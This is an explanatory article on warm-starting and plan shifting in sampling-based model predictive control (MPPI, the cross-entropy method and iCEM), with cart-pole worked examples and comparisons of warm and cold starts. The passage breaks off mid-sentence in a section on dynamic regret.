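# Warm-starting and plan shifting in sampling-based receding-horizon control

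## Planning by sampling at every step

Sampling-based receding-horizon control is a family of methods for controlling a machine using a model that predicts its motion. The controller draws many random sequences of future actions, simulates where each would lead, and combines the better ones into a plan for the next few seconds or less. It carries out only the first action of that plan, measures where the machine is, and plans again. Two such methods, model predictive path integral control (MPPI) and the cross-entropy method, recur throughout the literature. An early version of MPPI appears in Williams, Aldrich and Theodorou (2015), *Model Predictive Path Integral Control using Covariance Variable Importance Sampling*. The cross-entropy method is a general-purpose optimizer from the 1990s that roboticists later adopted for planning. Both methods run the model forward without differentiating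 it, so they can handle collisions, foot contacts and other abrupt events that trouble gradient-based optimizers.

At each planning step, a controller of this kind usually shifts the previous plan forward by one time step and searches around it, rather than starting from scratch. Engineers call this warm-starting.

### The cart and the pole

In the cart-pole problem, a cart slides along a frictionless track and carries a pole on a hinge. The pole starts nearly upright, and the controller has to keep it up by pushing the cart left or right. The hinge has no motor, so the controller can correct a lean to the right only by pushing the cart to the right, which brings the foot of the pole back under its top. Barto, Sutton and Anderson described this version of the problem in 1983, and it remains a standard test. In Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, a software version, an attempt fails once the pole leans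 more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the center.

The numbers below come from the setting in *Exploration as Feedback in Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (Ito, Honda and Wasa, 2026), which has a 1-kilogram cart, a 0.1-kilogram pole with a half-length of 0.5 meters, and a new push every 0.02 seconds. The *state* $x$ consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The *action* $u$ is the horizontal push in newtons. The *model* is a function $f$ that gives the next state from the current state and action, $x_{\tau+1} = f(x_\tau, u_\tau)$.

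An *action sequence* $U = (u_0, u_1, \dots, u_{H-1})$ lists the pushes for the next $H$ time steps, where $H$ is the *horizon*. To predict a sequence's effect, the controller applies $f$ to the current state and the first push, then to the resulting state and the second push, and so on. This simulated run is a *rollout*. Suppose the pole is at rest but leans by 0.05 radians, about 3 degrees. The equations of motion near the upright position imply that a push of about 0.54 newtons just stops the lean from accelerating. A rollout of twenty zero pushes, which covers 0.4 seconds, ends with the pole leaning by about 0.13 radians and picking up speed.

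The *cost* $J(U)$ condenses a rollout into one number. Ito and colleagues sum, over the time steps, 10 times the squared angle, the squared cart position, 0.1 times the squared velocities and 0.01 times the squared push. With these weights, a lean of 0.05 radians adds 0.025 to the cost at each time step, as much as a cart 16 centimeters off center. Pushing adds comparatively little, while falling over adds a great deal.

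However, a 20-step rollout lasts only 0.4 seconds, and a pole that nobody pushes takes a little more than half a second to pass Gymnasium's 12-degree limit, so the rollout never reaches the failure. A *terminal cost* addresses this by adding a penalty on the last state of the rollout to stand in for everything that would happen afterwards. For a linear model with quadratic costs, solving a matrix equation (the Riccati equation) gives a terminal cost that makes the exact solution over any finite horizon agree with the best controller over an infinite one. Ito and colleagues took their terminal cost from that equation. Classical theory often needs such a term to guarantee stability. Honda (2025) points out in his tutorial *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference* that sampling-based methods accept almost any cost function, but the framework by itself gives no formal guarantee of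 stability.

In the receding-horizon loop, the controller measures the state, searches for a low-cost action sequence from that state, applies the first push, and measures again 0.02 seconds later. The other nineteen pushes are based on predicted states, which may already be wrong because of a gust of wind or an error in the model. These later pushes still matter for choosing the first one, because a push that looks good for one time step can leave the cart racing toward the end of the track.

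The planner still has to find a good sequence. The crudest method, random shooting, draws many sequences, rolls each one out and keeps the best one. Honda notes that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the problem's dimension. Choosing one push per step over 20 steps is a 20-dimensional problem, and the walking robot in the experiments of Ito and colleagues, with 12 joint commands per step and a horizon of 10, has 120 dimensions. MPPI and the cross-entropy method therefore use the whole batch of candidates to guide the search, instead of discarding all but one.

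### One round of MPPI

The sequence that the controller currently holds is its *plan*, $\mu$. A *round* is one cycle of drawing candidates, scoring them and updating the plan, and the *proposal* is the distribution that supplies the candidates. In MPPI the proposal is a Gaussian with its center at the plan. Its spread, the *exploration covariance* $\Sigma$, sets how far candidates typically lie from the plan. One round with $K$ candidates consists of

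$$U^{(k)} \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \Sigma), \qquad w_k = \frac{e^{-J(U^{(k)})/\lambda}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{-J(U^{(j)})/\lambda}}, \qquad \mu_{\text{new}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, U^{(k)}.$$

The new plan is thus a weighted average of the candidates, and the *temperature* $\lambda$ sets how sharply cheap candidates outweigh expensive ones.

In this example round, the pole leans to the right, the horizon is 3 steps, and the current plan is three pushes of zero. Each sampled push varies independently around its planned value with a standard deviation of 1 newton. The costs are invented to keep the arithmetic simple enough to check by hand.

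| Candidate | Pushes (newtons) | Cost | MPPI weight at $\lambda = 1$ | Among the best two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.5, −0.1 | 1 | 0.657 | yes |
| B | 1.4, −0.2, 0.3 | 2 | 0.242 | yes |
| C | 0.3, 0.8, 0.6 | 3 | 0.089 | no |
| D | −0.4, 0.7, −0.5 | 5 | 0.012 | no |
| E | −1.1, −0.6, 0.2 | 8 | 0.001 | no |

Candidate B's cost is one unit higher than A's, so its weight is smaller by a factor of $e$, about 2.7. Candidate E, which pushes the wrong way, gets almost no weight. Averaging the three columns of pushes with these weights gives the new plan (0.95, 0.36, 0.05). If the controller stops here, it pushes the cart to the right with 0.95 newtons. At a temperature of 10, the same five candidates would give a first push of 0.41, fairly close to their unweighted average of 0.22. At a temperature of 0.1, the new plan would match candidate A to within rounding.

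Real controllers do this on a larger scale. In *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017) drove a one-fifth-scale car around a dirt track. They give the example of sampling 1,200 candidates of 2.5 seconds each, 40 times a second, or about 4.8 million calls to the vehicle model every second. The rollouts are independent, so a graphics processor can run them in parallel.

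The exponential weights come from a problem about distributions. Let $p$ be the *base distribution*, a fixed distribution over action sequences that describes what the controller would do before any scoring. Usually this is noise around zero push, though it can also be noise around some reference behavior. In Honda's derivation the target is the distribution $q$ that makes

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[J(U)] + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$$

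as small as possible, and the solution is $q^*(U) \propto e^{-J(U)/\lambda}\, p(U)$. The second term is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, the average of $\log\,(q(U)/p(U))$ over sequences $U$ that come from $q$. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and grows as $q$ puts probability where $p$ has little, but its value can change when $q$ and $p$ trade places, so it is not a distance in the strict sense.

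For two Gaussians with the same covariance, the KL divergence is half the squared distance between their means, measured in standard deviations. In the round above, the divergence between the starting plan and the updated one is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.95^2 + 0.36^2 + 0.05^2) \approx 0.52$. The temperature sets how strongly such moves are penalized. At a high temperature, $q^*$ stays close to the base distribution almost regardless of cost. As the temperature approaches zero, the base distribution stops mattering, except that it must give the lowest-cost sequence some probability.

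In the example, the proposal and the base distribution are the same noise around zero, but they can differ. When they do, Williams and colleagues multiply each weight by the ratio of the base density to the proposal density at that candidate, which favors candidates that are more likely under the base distribution. The plain formula, as Honda and Ito and colleagues write it, omits this ratio and in effect treats the current proposal as the base distribution.

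### One round of the cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method also draws candidates from a Gaussian around the plan, but it replaces the smooth weights with a cutoff. It ranks the candidates by cost, keeps the cheapest $M$ of them, the *elites*, and refits the Gaussian to those. With $E$ for the set of elites, and separately for every entry of the sequence,

$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{k \in E} U^{(k)}, \qquad \sigma^2_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{k \in E} \left(U^{(k)} - \mu_{\text{new}}\right)^2.$$

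The two elites are A and B from the table. The new plan is (1.15, 0.15, 0.10), and the standard deviations fall from 1 newton to 0.25, 0.35 and 0.20. Two elites are far too few in practice, and with more of them the spread would still shrink, but more slowly.

The cross-entropy method weights A and B equally, although B costs twice as much. Raising B's cost to 2.9 would not change the cross-entropy result, since B would still rank second, but it would reduce B's MPPI weight from 0.24 to 0.11. Williams and colleagues regard this sensitivity to cost as an advantage of MPPI in planning, because elites can differ greatly in cost. Using ranks also has an advantage: multiplying every cost by ten does not affect the cross-entropy method, but in MPPI it has the same effect as dividing the temperature by ten.

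A second round would use the refitted, narrower spread to draw new candidates around (1.15, 0.15, 0.10), and a third would narrow it again. *Sample-efficient Cross-Entropy Method for Real-time Planning* (Pinneri, Sawant and colleagues, 2020) describes this as two nested loops. The inner loop repeats rounds while the machine's state stays fixed, and the outer loop executes an action and moves to the next control step. Because a few elites determine many means and variances, implementations commonly add momentum, $\mu_{\text{new}} = \alpha\mu + (1-\alpha)\,\mu_{\text{elite}}$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, so that one lucky batch does not shift the plan too far.

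After several rounds, the search approaches a local optimum or, with luck, the best plan overall. A *local optimum* is a plan that no small change improves, even though a very different plan may have a lower cost.

Implementations often depart from this textbook pattern. Williams and colleagues kept the spread constant in the cross-entropy controller they built for their car, because a spread that had shrunk around one good trajectory was a disadvantage when the surroundings changed a few time steps later. MPPI usually runs a single round per control step, although *Generalized Model Predictive Path Integral Control as Expectation–Maximization* (Wang, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2026) notes that practical systems may repeat the update several times before acting. Extra rounds take time, and *Smooth Sampling-Based Model Predictive Control Using Deterministic Samples* (2026) reports that standard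 MPPI was the fastest method in its comparison at 100 samples because it does not iterate.

Both updates produce an average sequence that has not been rolled out, so its cost is unknown. In the example, (0.95, 0.36, 0.05) is not one of the five candidates. This is often harmless, but with an obstacle straight ahead, averaging a swerve to the left and a swerve to the right leads to a collision. Pinneri and colleagues instead execute the first action of the best sequence they have scored, and add the mean to the last batch so that it is scored too.

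### Selection and control

*Selection vs Control* (Abram Demski, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of optimization. *Selection* generates options, evaluates them and picks among them, as when a planner scores five candidate sequences and keeps the best. Simulated annealing is also selection, since it tries a series of candidate solutions and outputs one. *Control*, such as keeping a real pole upright, steers a single process that cannot be rerun. A heat-seeking missile does this when it corrects its course from sensor readings during its only flight.

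The round in the table started from a plan of zeros, so its candidates came straight from the base distribution. A controller could begin every control step this way, without using the result of the previous search. This is called a *cold start*. However, sampling from the base distribution rarely produces anything useful. In their 2015 paper, Williams and colleagues compared it to switching a machine on and waiting for its natural noise to do something interesting. With a *warm start*, the controller takes the plan (0.95, 0.36, 0.05) from one control step, removes the push it has already applied, and uses the rest as the center of the next proposal, 0.02 seconds later, when the pole is in a slightly different place.

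## How one plan becomes the starting point of the next

Suppose the cart-pole controller plans five pushes ahead and its current plan is (0.9, 0.5, 0.2, −0.1, −0.3), in newtons. It applies the first push, and 0.02 seconds later it drops that push from the plan and moves the other four forward one place. This leaves (0.5, 0.2, −0.1, −0.3) and an empty fifth place. The controller fills that place with a number so that the plan again covers five time steps, then searches around the completed plan in the next round. Dropping, moving and filling together are called the *shift*.

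Moving the pushes forward keeps each one at the time the planner chose for it. Without this shift, the search would start from a plan that repeats the 0.9-newton push and applies every later push one step late. Even a gust of wind seldom moves the cart far in 0.02 seconds, so the four remaining pushes are still a reasonable guess.

*Deep Model Predictive Optimization* (2023) uses a function $\Phi$, called the *shift model*, to turn the old solution into the starting parameters of the next search, $\tilde{\theta}_{t+1} = \Phi(\theta_t)$. The shift described above is one choice of $\Phi$. A $\Phi$ that always returned zeros would amount to a cold start.

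A planner can also issue commands more often than once per time step of its plan, as the surface-vessel planner in *MPPI-based Informative Trajectory Planning for Search and Capture of Drifting Targets* (2026) does. It predicts in coarse steps because fine ones over a long horizon would take too long to compute. It shifts the plan forward once per coarse step and reuses it unshifted in between. If each entry in the plan covered one second and the vessel received five commands a second, the plan would shift at every fifth command.

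### Filling the last place

The table shows the example plan under four ways of filling the fifth place. The random and policy values are invented.

| Fill rule | Plan after the shift |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0.5, 0.2, −0.1, −0.3, **0** |
| Repeat the last action | 0.5, 0.2, −0.1, −0.3, **−0.3** |
| Random action | 0.5, 0.2, −0.1, −0.3, **0.7** |
| Action of a policy | 0.5, 0.2, −0.1, −0.3, **−0.2** |

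The simplest rule is to append a zero input to the shifted plan. *Consensus-Based Optimization of Path-Integral Free Energy for Model Predictive Control* (Inoue, Huang and Kalise, 2026) defines a shift operator that appends a terminal input, and its code sets that input to zero. This rule suits machines for which doing nothing is harmless. If a hovering drone's action is its total thrust, appending zero would make every new plan end in a short fall.

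Pinneri and colleagues repeat the last action when they shift the mean of their cross-entropy planner. This works well when good actions change slowly from one step to the next, but less well when the old plan ended in the middle of a quick correction, because the new plan prolongs the correction.

A random last action is common in game-playing programs that use rolling-horizon evolution. These programs keep a population of action sequences, recombine and mutate them at every step of the game, and play the first action of the best one. In *Rolling Horizon Evolutionary Algorithms for General Video Game Playing* (Gaina, Devlin and colleagues, 2020), every sequence loses its first action and gains a random one at the end. Ending the mean of a Gaussian with a random action would shift the whole proposal for no reason. A random action does less harm in an individual candidate, because the planner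 scores each candidate before relying on it. Pinneri and colleagues therefore repeat the last action in the mean and append a random one to each old candidate they carry over.

The fourth rule needs a *policy*, a function that returns an action for any state. The controller simulates the four remaining pushes and appends the policy's action for the predicted final state.

For a linear model with quadratic costs, it is possible to work out what a good fill is worth. Let $\ell(x,u)$ be the cost of one time step, $V$ the terminal cost from the Riccati equation, and $\kappa(x)$ the push that the best infinite-horizon controller would apply in state $x$. Then $V(x)$ is the total future cost under that controller, which means that $V(x_H) = \ell(x_H, \kappa(x_H)) + V(x_{H+1})$. If the cart moves exactly as the model predicted and the controller fills the last place with $\kappa(x_H)$, the costs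 of the old and the shifted plan satisfy

$$J(U_{\text{shifted}}) = J(U) - \ell(x_0, u_0).$$

When the shifted plan's last slot is filled with the policy's push $\kappa(x_H)$, its cost is lower than the old plan's by exactly the cost of the step just taken, even before the planner draws new candidates. Any other fill $v$ adds a penalty $c\,(v - \kappa(x_H))^2$, where $c$ is a positive constant that depends on the model and the cost weights. The cart-pole behaves almost linearly near the upright position, so the same relation holds approximately there.

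The planner also has time to repair a poor fill. With the 20-step horizon of Ito and colleagues, it revises a new last entry 20 times before applying it to the cart 0.38 seconds later, compared with three times for a three-step horizon. The fill rule matters more over long runs, where it influences how far the plan drifts from its base distribution.

### What each planner carries

MPPI carries only the mean from one plan to the next. In the standard method, as Inoue and colleagues describe it, the planner applies the first entry of the weighted average to the machine and uses the rest as the initial guess for the next control period, while the covariance stays fixed. The planner discards the candidates and their weights. *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora, 2026) also describes the shifted sequence as the typical warm start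 for MPPI. In its system, a language model turns a passenger's requests, such as a gentler ride, into new cost weights for the planner. With the usual warm start, the first search after such a change begins from a plan optimized for the old weights.

The cross-entropy method (CEM) narrows its spread during the rounds, so it also needs a rule for what spread to use at the next control step. A planner that kept the narrowed spread would hardly search at all. The variant that Pinneri and colleagues call CEM-MPC therefore shifts the mean and resets the spread to its initial value. Their *vanilla* CEM uses a cold start, beginning every control step with a mean of zeros and the initial spread.

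Some planners combine the previous plan with newly generated actions in one proposal. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (Goh, Yang and Luan, 2026) builds on TD-MPC2, a planner that predicts with a learned model instead of a physics simulator. TD-MPC2 shifts the mean of its previous plan by one position and also draws a fraction of its candidates from a trained policy, starting from the current state, so some candidates still come from a sensible source when the shifted mean is useless.

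Inoue and colleagues' own planner, CBO-MPPI, keeps many plans at once as a set of centers. It runs a small MPPI batch around each center and moves the centers toward the better ones over several rounds. At the end of the control step, it shifts every center and adds a small random disturbance made of slow cosine waves. The executed action comes from a weighted average of the candidates around the best center, and the planner does not carry that averaged sequence into the next step.

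Game-playing programs with a *shift buffer* carry the whole population of action sequences into the next plan, which creates a mismatch that carrying a single mean mostly avoids. Suppose the best sequence begins with a step left and another begins with a step right. The program steps left, and both sequences lose their first action. The second now contains moves that the planner scored after a step right. Gaina and colleagues mention a possible extension that would keep only the sequences whose first action matches the one played. Their program can multiply the old scores by 0.9 or 0.99 so that they count for less in the new situation.

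| Planner | Carried to the next control step | Renewed |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla CEM | nothing | mean and spread |
| MPPI | mean | all candidates, with the same covariance |
| CEM-MPC | mean | spread and all candidates |
| TD-MPC2 | mean | candidates, some of them from a policy |
| iCEM, the improved CEM of Pinneri and colleagues | mean and 0.3 of the last elites | spread and the other candidates |
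| CBO-MPPI | every center, slightly disturbed | candidates around each center |
| Rolling-horizon evolution with a shift buffer | whole population | last action of each sequence |

*Real-time Sampling-based Model Predictive Control based on Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2022) blends warm and cold starts using a *warm ratio* $\eta$ between 0 and 1. The starting parameters are $1-\eta$ times the default plus $\eta$ times the shifted solution. With a default of zero and $\eta = 0.5$, the first four entries of the example would become 0.25, 0.10, −0.05 and −0.15. Blending reduces reliance on the previous solution, which may come from too little optimization or from an inaccurate model.

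*Unified Generation-Refinement Planning* (2025) reaches a similar compromise in a planner for robots that move among pedestrians. The planner uses a generative model that turns random noise into a trajectory over a series of small steps. It adds some noise to its previous solution and starts partway through the series, rather than starting from pure noise. Adding more noise lets the new trajectory differ more from the old one, which helps when the surroundings have changed a lot.

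When the robot-arm planner *VP-STO* (2022) finds a valid motion, it shifts that motion forward for the next step and samples from a narrower distribution around it. Otherwise, it discards the result, starts from a straight-line guess and samples widely.

### iCEM

A planner that carries only its mean discards a great deal of computation. Pinneri and colleagues estimate that a standard cross-entropy planner, with the settings of an influential earlier system, throws away about 55,000 sampled actions at every control step. Their improved version, iCEM, keeps some of them. At each control step it proceeds as follows:

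1. It shifts the final mean of the previous control step and repeats the last entry. Only the very first control step starts from a constant sequence.
2. It resets the spread to its initial value, 0.5 in the experiments with a simulator.
3. It sets the number of new samples for the round. Each round uses fewer than the one before, by a factor of 1.25, but never fewer than twice the number of elites.
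4. It draws the samples around the mean and clips every action to the permitted range.
5. In the first round, it adds 30% of the last elites from the previous control step, each shifted and completed with a random action. In later rounds, it adds 30% of the elites from the round before.
6. In the final round, it adds the mean itself as a candidate.
7. It scores all candidates, selects the elites, and refits the mean and spread with momentum. It then returns to step 3 until it has used up its rounds.
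8. It executes the first action of the best elite sequence.

The samples in step 4 use *colored noise*, in which consecutive actions are similar. Independent noise pushes a joint back and forth, so the pushes largely cancel, while correlated noise pushes the same way for a while and moves the machine farther. Pinneri and colleagues tune the strength of the correlation to the task. They use little for a running robot, which needs quick alternating movements, and much more for a hand that carries a ball to a target.

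The 30% limit in step 5 lets the planner reuse a few good sequences while still searching widely. By the end of a control step the elites lie close together, because several rounds have narrowed the search. If all of them were carried over, they would probably rank above most of the fresh candidates in the first round of the next step, and the refitted spread would be as narrow as theirs. Suppose, as an invented example, that a planner keeps ten elites, the old elites have a standard deviation of 0.05, and the fresh candidates are drawn with a standard deviation of 0.5. If all ten old elites are carried over and selected again, the spread drops to 0.05 in a single round. If only three are carried over and the other seven places go to fresh candidates whose standard deviation is 0.4, the spread stays near 0.34, provided both groups have the same mean.

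Pinneri and colleagues tested iCEM in the MuJoCo physics simulator, with the simulator also serving as the planner's model so that model errors would not affect the comparison. In three of the tasks, a two-legged "half-cheetah" runs, a humanoid stands up from lying down, and a robot arm carries a box to a target. In the others, a hand with 24 degrees of freedom opens a door or moves a ball to a target. One version of the door task rewards the hand for approaching the handle, while the other, *sparse* version gives no reward until the door opens. The arm's task is also sparse, since its reward does not change until the box moves. The planning horizon is 30 steps in every task.

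The *budget* is the number of sequences a planner may roll out per control step. At a budget of 100, iCEM runs three rounds, the first with 40 samples, and CEM-MPC runs two rounds of 50. The table gives the mean reward for the first two tasks and the success rate for the others, with iCEM first and CEM-MPC second in each cell. The results cover 100 runs for the box task and 50 for the rest.

| Task | Budget 100 | Budget 300 | Budget 500 |
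|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah running (reward) | 5,236 / 699 | 7,633 / 3,682 | 8,756 / 5,059 |
| Humanoid standing up (reward) | 368,000 / 155,000 | 411,000 / 163,000 | 416,000 / 164,000 |
| Carrying a box | 0.81 / 0.29 | 0.95 / 0.64 | 0.96 / 0.75 |
| Opening a door | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 |
| Opening a door, sparse reward | 0.96 / 0.0 | 0.96 / 0.0 | 0.98 / 0.0 |
| Moving a ball | 0.9 / 0.0 | 1.0 / 0.22 | 1.0 / 0.62 |

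The gaps are large, but they are weak evidence about warm versus cold starts, because CEM-MPC already shifts its mean. They measure the combined effect of what iCEM adds: colored noise, two kinds of reused elites, execution of the best sequence, clipping, and a falling number of samples. A shifted mean alone may help little, as in the sparse door task. Until some candidate opens the door, the previous plan has earned no reward and gives the next search little to build on, and CEM-MPC fails in every run at all three budgets.

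The study's plots of performance against budget also include vanilla CEM, which starts cold. Vanilla CEM lacks CEM-MPC's momentum, so any performance difference between them combines the effects of the shifted mean and momentum.

The study's ablations come closer to isolating the effect of memory. Pinneri and colleagues removed each feature from iCEM individually and also added each one individually to CEM-MPC. Colored noise consistently had the largest effect, followed by reusing elites between rounds, reusing them between control steps, and executing the best action. No single addition matched the performance of the full set, and the features mattered most at small budgets. Reusing elites was particularly helpful in the box task, where it is useful to keep a plan that already moves the box. Because the planner shifts its mean anyway, the ablation still measures only the added value of carrying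 elites over.

### Planners that start cold

Some recent planners reset their search at every planning call. *Bilinear World Models* (Pariente, Boero and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with two earlier *world models*, learned models that compress camera images into a short list of numbers and predict how those numbers change. In the real-time tests, the planner for both earlier models is iCEM. This version of iCEM keeps the colored noise and passes the best five sequences from one round to the next, but it shifts nothing between planning calls. Each call starts from a distribution with a mean of zero unless someone supplies an initial sequence.

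Their own planner uses the model's sensitivities to improve one sequence directly. For two of the four tasks, it first scores a set of possible starting sequences, 16 in one task and 64 in the other, and begins from the one with the lowest cost. The set includes random perturbations, sequences that follow the gradient, and the current warm start, so the previous plan is used only if it scores best.

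Part of the difference comes from when these planners replan. In the real-time tests, where the target keeps moving, each planner computes a new plan only after it has used up the current one, so a shift would have nothing left to move forward. The benefit of a warm start depends on replanning while most of the old plan is still unused.

The planner in *Temporal-Distance-JEPA* (Bai and Xiong, 2026) executes only the first block of actions before planning again. The paper's pseudocode for both the cross-entropy method and iCEM initializes the mean and spread at each call, and its iCEM also starts each call with no stored elites. With 300 candidates per round and a horizon of five steps, the iCEM planner still reached the goal in every trial of a task in which an agent has to pass through an opening between two rooms. A planner with a short horizon and many rollouts can evidently succeed without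 reusing its previous plan.

These two 2026 studies use the name iCEM for planners without the memory between control steps that Pinneri and colleagues built into the original, so results reported for iCEM do not necessarily come from a warm-started planner.

### Measuring warm against cold

Rolling-horizon evolution makes the comparison easy to set up because the shift buffer can be turned on or off. In *The N-Tuple Bandit Evolutionary Algorithm for Game Agent Optimisation* (2018), the algorithm starts every game step with a population of random sequences when the buffer is off. When it is on, the algorithm shifts the previous population and fills the last places at random.

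Gaina and colleagues included this switch in a tuning experiment with 20 small video games, including versions of arcade classics and puzzle games. Their program had about 400 million possible configurations. For each game, an automatic optimizer tried 1,500 of them and scored each by its win rate over five levels, each played once. In 17 of the 20 games, the highest win rates came with the shift buffer on.

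This is broad support for warm starts, though not a controlled test. The optimizer changed many settings at once, win rates from five attempts are noisy, and the search began from the best configuration already known for each game. Gaina and colleagues note that a setting may have had little influence on the result. In *Sea Quest*, the win rate rose from 65% to 84%, but the new configuration combined a shift buffer with longer sequences, a larger population and extra random simulations at the end of each sequence. In *Camel Race*, it rose from 11% to 41%, again with many simultaneous changes.

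Goh and colleagues made a more direct comparison using their system, Fast-TD-MPC. In familiar states, a small neural network trained to imitate the planner chooses the action in a fraction of a millisecond. When a state looks unfamiliar, the system calls the full TD-MPC2 planner, which takes about 26 milliseconds. By then the planner's stored plan is out of date, because if the network has acted for $K$ steps, the first $K$ entries are for time steps that have already passed.

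The experiments compared two ways of restarting the planner. The warm version shifts the stored plan by $K$ places and reuses what remains if $K$ is smaller than $H - 1$. Otherwise it starts cold. The other version discards the stored plan every time and starts from zero, guided by candidates from the trained policy. Both versions ran on the same tasks and settings, drawn from four benchmark collections, and a paired t-test assessed whether the differences exceeded chance.

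Goh and colleagues found no significant difference between warm and cold starts in return, the total reward collected ($t = 1.31$, $p = 0.19$), or in how often the system called the planner ($p = 0.78$). Return also did not differ significantly under disturbances such as sensor noise and sudden kicks ($t = -0.78$, $p = 0.44$). They chose the cold start because it is simpler.

The test supports only limited conclusions about warm starts in general. The warm version often has little to reuse. With a horizon of three steps, for example, some of the old plan remains only if the gap is one step. The cold version can use the policy's candidates, which an ordinary MPPI controller with zero-mean noise lacks. These candidates give a cold search a useful starting point, although the policy performs worse alone than the full planner does, scoring 560 against 820 on one of the benchmark collections.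 Fast-TD-MPC also shifts the previous mean as usual whenever it plans at two consecutive steps, so both versions are warm-started in that case. The test therefore doesn't compare warm and cold starts in the ordinary case, when the old plan is only one step old and a warm start has the most to offer.

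## How separate rounds of sampling add up to one search through time

A controller that replans at every time step and shifts its plan revises each action many times before executing it. An action enters at the end of the plan and moves one place forward with every shift, so it passes through all $H$ places before the controller applies it. If the planner runs $R$ rounds of sampling per control step, the action goes through $H \times R$ rounds.

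Suppose the horizon is 30 steps and the planner runs one round of 1,000 candidates per control step. It computes only 1,000 rollouts at each step, yet 30,000 candidates contribute to each action it executes, because every rollout varies all thirty pushes in the plan and so counts toward thirty different actions. To give its plan thirty rounds, a cold-started planner would have to run them all within one control step, which takes thirty times the computation. With a new push every 0.02 seconds, the warm-started planner spreads them over 0.58 seconds of the cart's motion. The first action after the planner is switched on goes through only one round and the second through two. The thirtieth action and all later ones go through thirty.

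### Thirty rounds on thirty different problems

The conditions for scoring an action vary across the thirty rounds. The table tracks the push that the controller will apply at time step 29, counting from zero.

| Control step | Place in the plan | State in which the push acts | Planned pushes after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30th | predicted 29 steps ahead | none, only the terminal cost |
| 15 | 15th | predicted 14 steps ahead | 15 |
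| 29 | 1st | measured | 29 |

In the first of these rounds, the candidates also differ in the 29 earlier pushes, which account for most of the differences in cost. The weights therefore carry little information about the last push, which affects only its own small cost and the terminal cost. By the thirtieth round, the same push comes first in the plan, so it acts on the measured state and influences everything that follows. Each round in between starts from a newly measured state and tests the push with a somewhat different continuation.

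Thirty rounds of sampling spread over time therefore improve the current plan less than thirty rounds on the current problem would. The difference depends on how similar each problem is to the next.

### Why the shifted plan fits the next problem

Two successive planning problems share all their actions except the first and the last. At step 0 the planner chooses pushes 0 to 29, and at step 1 it chooses pushes 1 to 30. If the model predicted the new state correctly, the 29 shared pushes lead through the same predicted states as before.

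Whether the old plan remains optimal after its first step depends on the terminal cost. With the terminal cost from the Riccati equation, the best 30-step plan is the first 30 steps of the best infinite plan. After the controller executes the first push, the remaining 29 are the first 29 steps of the best infinite plan from the new state. Adding the optimal policy's next push gives the best 30-step plan from that state.

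A planner with no terminal cost lacks this property. Its lowest-cost final push is always zero, because pushing adds control cost and any benefit comes after the horizon ends. One control step later, that push is 29th in the plan, where its effect on the next state counts, so zero may no longer be the best value. The search therefore has to correct the tail of the plan at every step, even if the world behaves exactly as the model predicts. A good terminal cost keeps this correction small.

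### The planner as an online learner

*An Online Learning Approach to Model Predictive Control* (Wagener, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) formalizes this process as *online learning*. In each round, a learner makes a decision, sees a loss function that scores it, and uses what it has seen to make the next decision. The loss function may change from round to round, and the learner cannot take a decision back.

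In their account, the decision in round $t$ is the shifted plan, or more exactly the parameters $\tilde\theta_t$ of the proposal that the shift produces. The loss $\ell_t$ is the planning objective from the measured state $x_t$. Executing an action moves the machine to a new state and thereby fixes the next loss function. The controller then improves the plan, acts, and shifts:

$$\theta_t = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \gamma_t \langle g_t, \theta\rangle + D(\theta \,\|\, \tilde\theta_t), \qquad \tilde\theta_{t+1} = \Phi(\theta_t).$$

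Here $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss at the shifted plan, $\gamma_t$ is a step size, and $\Phi$ is the shift model. The first term favors moving downhill on the loss. The second is a *Bregman divergence*, such as squared distance or the KL divergence, and penalizes moving away from the shifted plan. This algorithm is *dynamic mirror descent*, and Wagener and colleagues call the resulting family of controllers DMD-MPC. The penalty depends on distance from the latest plan, not from the base distribution, so small moves can accumulate over many rounds.

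Familiar planners follow from particular choices of loss, divergence and step size.

| Loss | Divergence | Step size | Resulting method |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log \mathbb{E}\,[e^{-J(U)/\lambda}]$ | KL | 1, with the covariance fixed | MPPI |
| $-\log$ of the probability that $J(U)$ stays below a threshold | KL | 1, updating mean and spread | cross-entropy method |
| any | squared distance | any | ordinary gradient descent |
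| expected cost, linear model, quadratic costs | quadratic, matched to the curvature of the loss | 1 | exact optimum in one step |

For the cross-entropy method, the threshold is the cost of the worst elite. With a Gaussian proposal and the MPPI loss, the update of the mean becomes

$$\mu_{\text{new}} = (1-\gamma)\,\tilde\mu + \gamma \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,U^{(k)}.$$

Standard MPPI uses this update with $\gamma$ fixed at 1. In the earlier example, where the plan was three zeros and the weighted average was (0.95, 0.36, 0.05), a step size of 0.6 would give (0.57, 0.22, 0.03). Momentum in cross-entropy planners has the same effect, with $\alpha = 1 - \gamma$.

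In *Learning to Optimize in Model Predictive Control*, Sacks and Boots (2022) compare the formula to a recurrent neural network. The warm-started distribution acts as the memory, and the step size acts as a gate that controls how much of that memory is kept. They trained a network to set the gate and propose the update by imitating an MPPI controller that used many more samples. In simulated robot tasks, the learned update could outperform a standard controller with the same number of samples.

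#### Dynamic regret

A learner facing changing losses cannot fairly be compared with one fixed decision. *Dynamic regret* compares it with the best decision in every round:

$$\text{Regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(\tilde\theta_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(\theta_t^{*}),$$

where $\theta_t^{*}$ minimizes $\ell_t$. The sum scores each shifted plan before the new round of sampling improves it, so it measures how well one step's planning prepared for the next. Wagener and colleagues cite a 2013 result by Eric Hall and Rebecca Willett, who showed that the regret of dynamic mirror descent scales with

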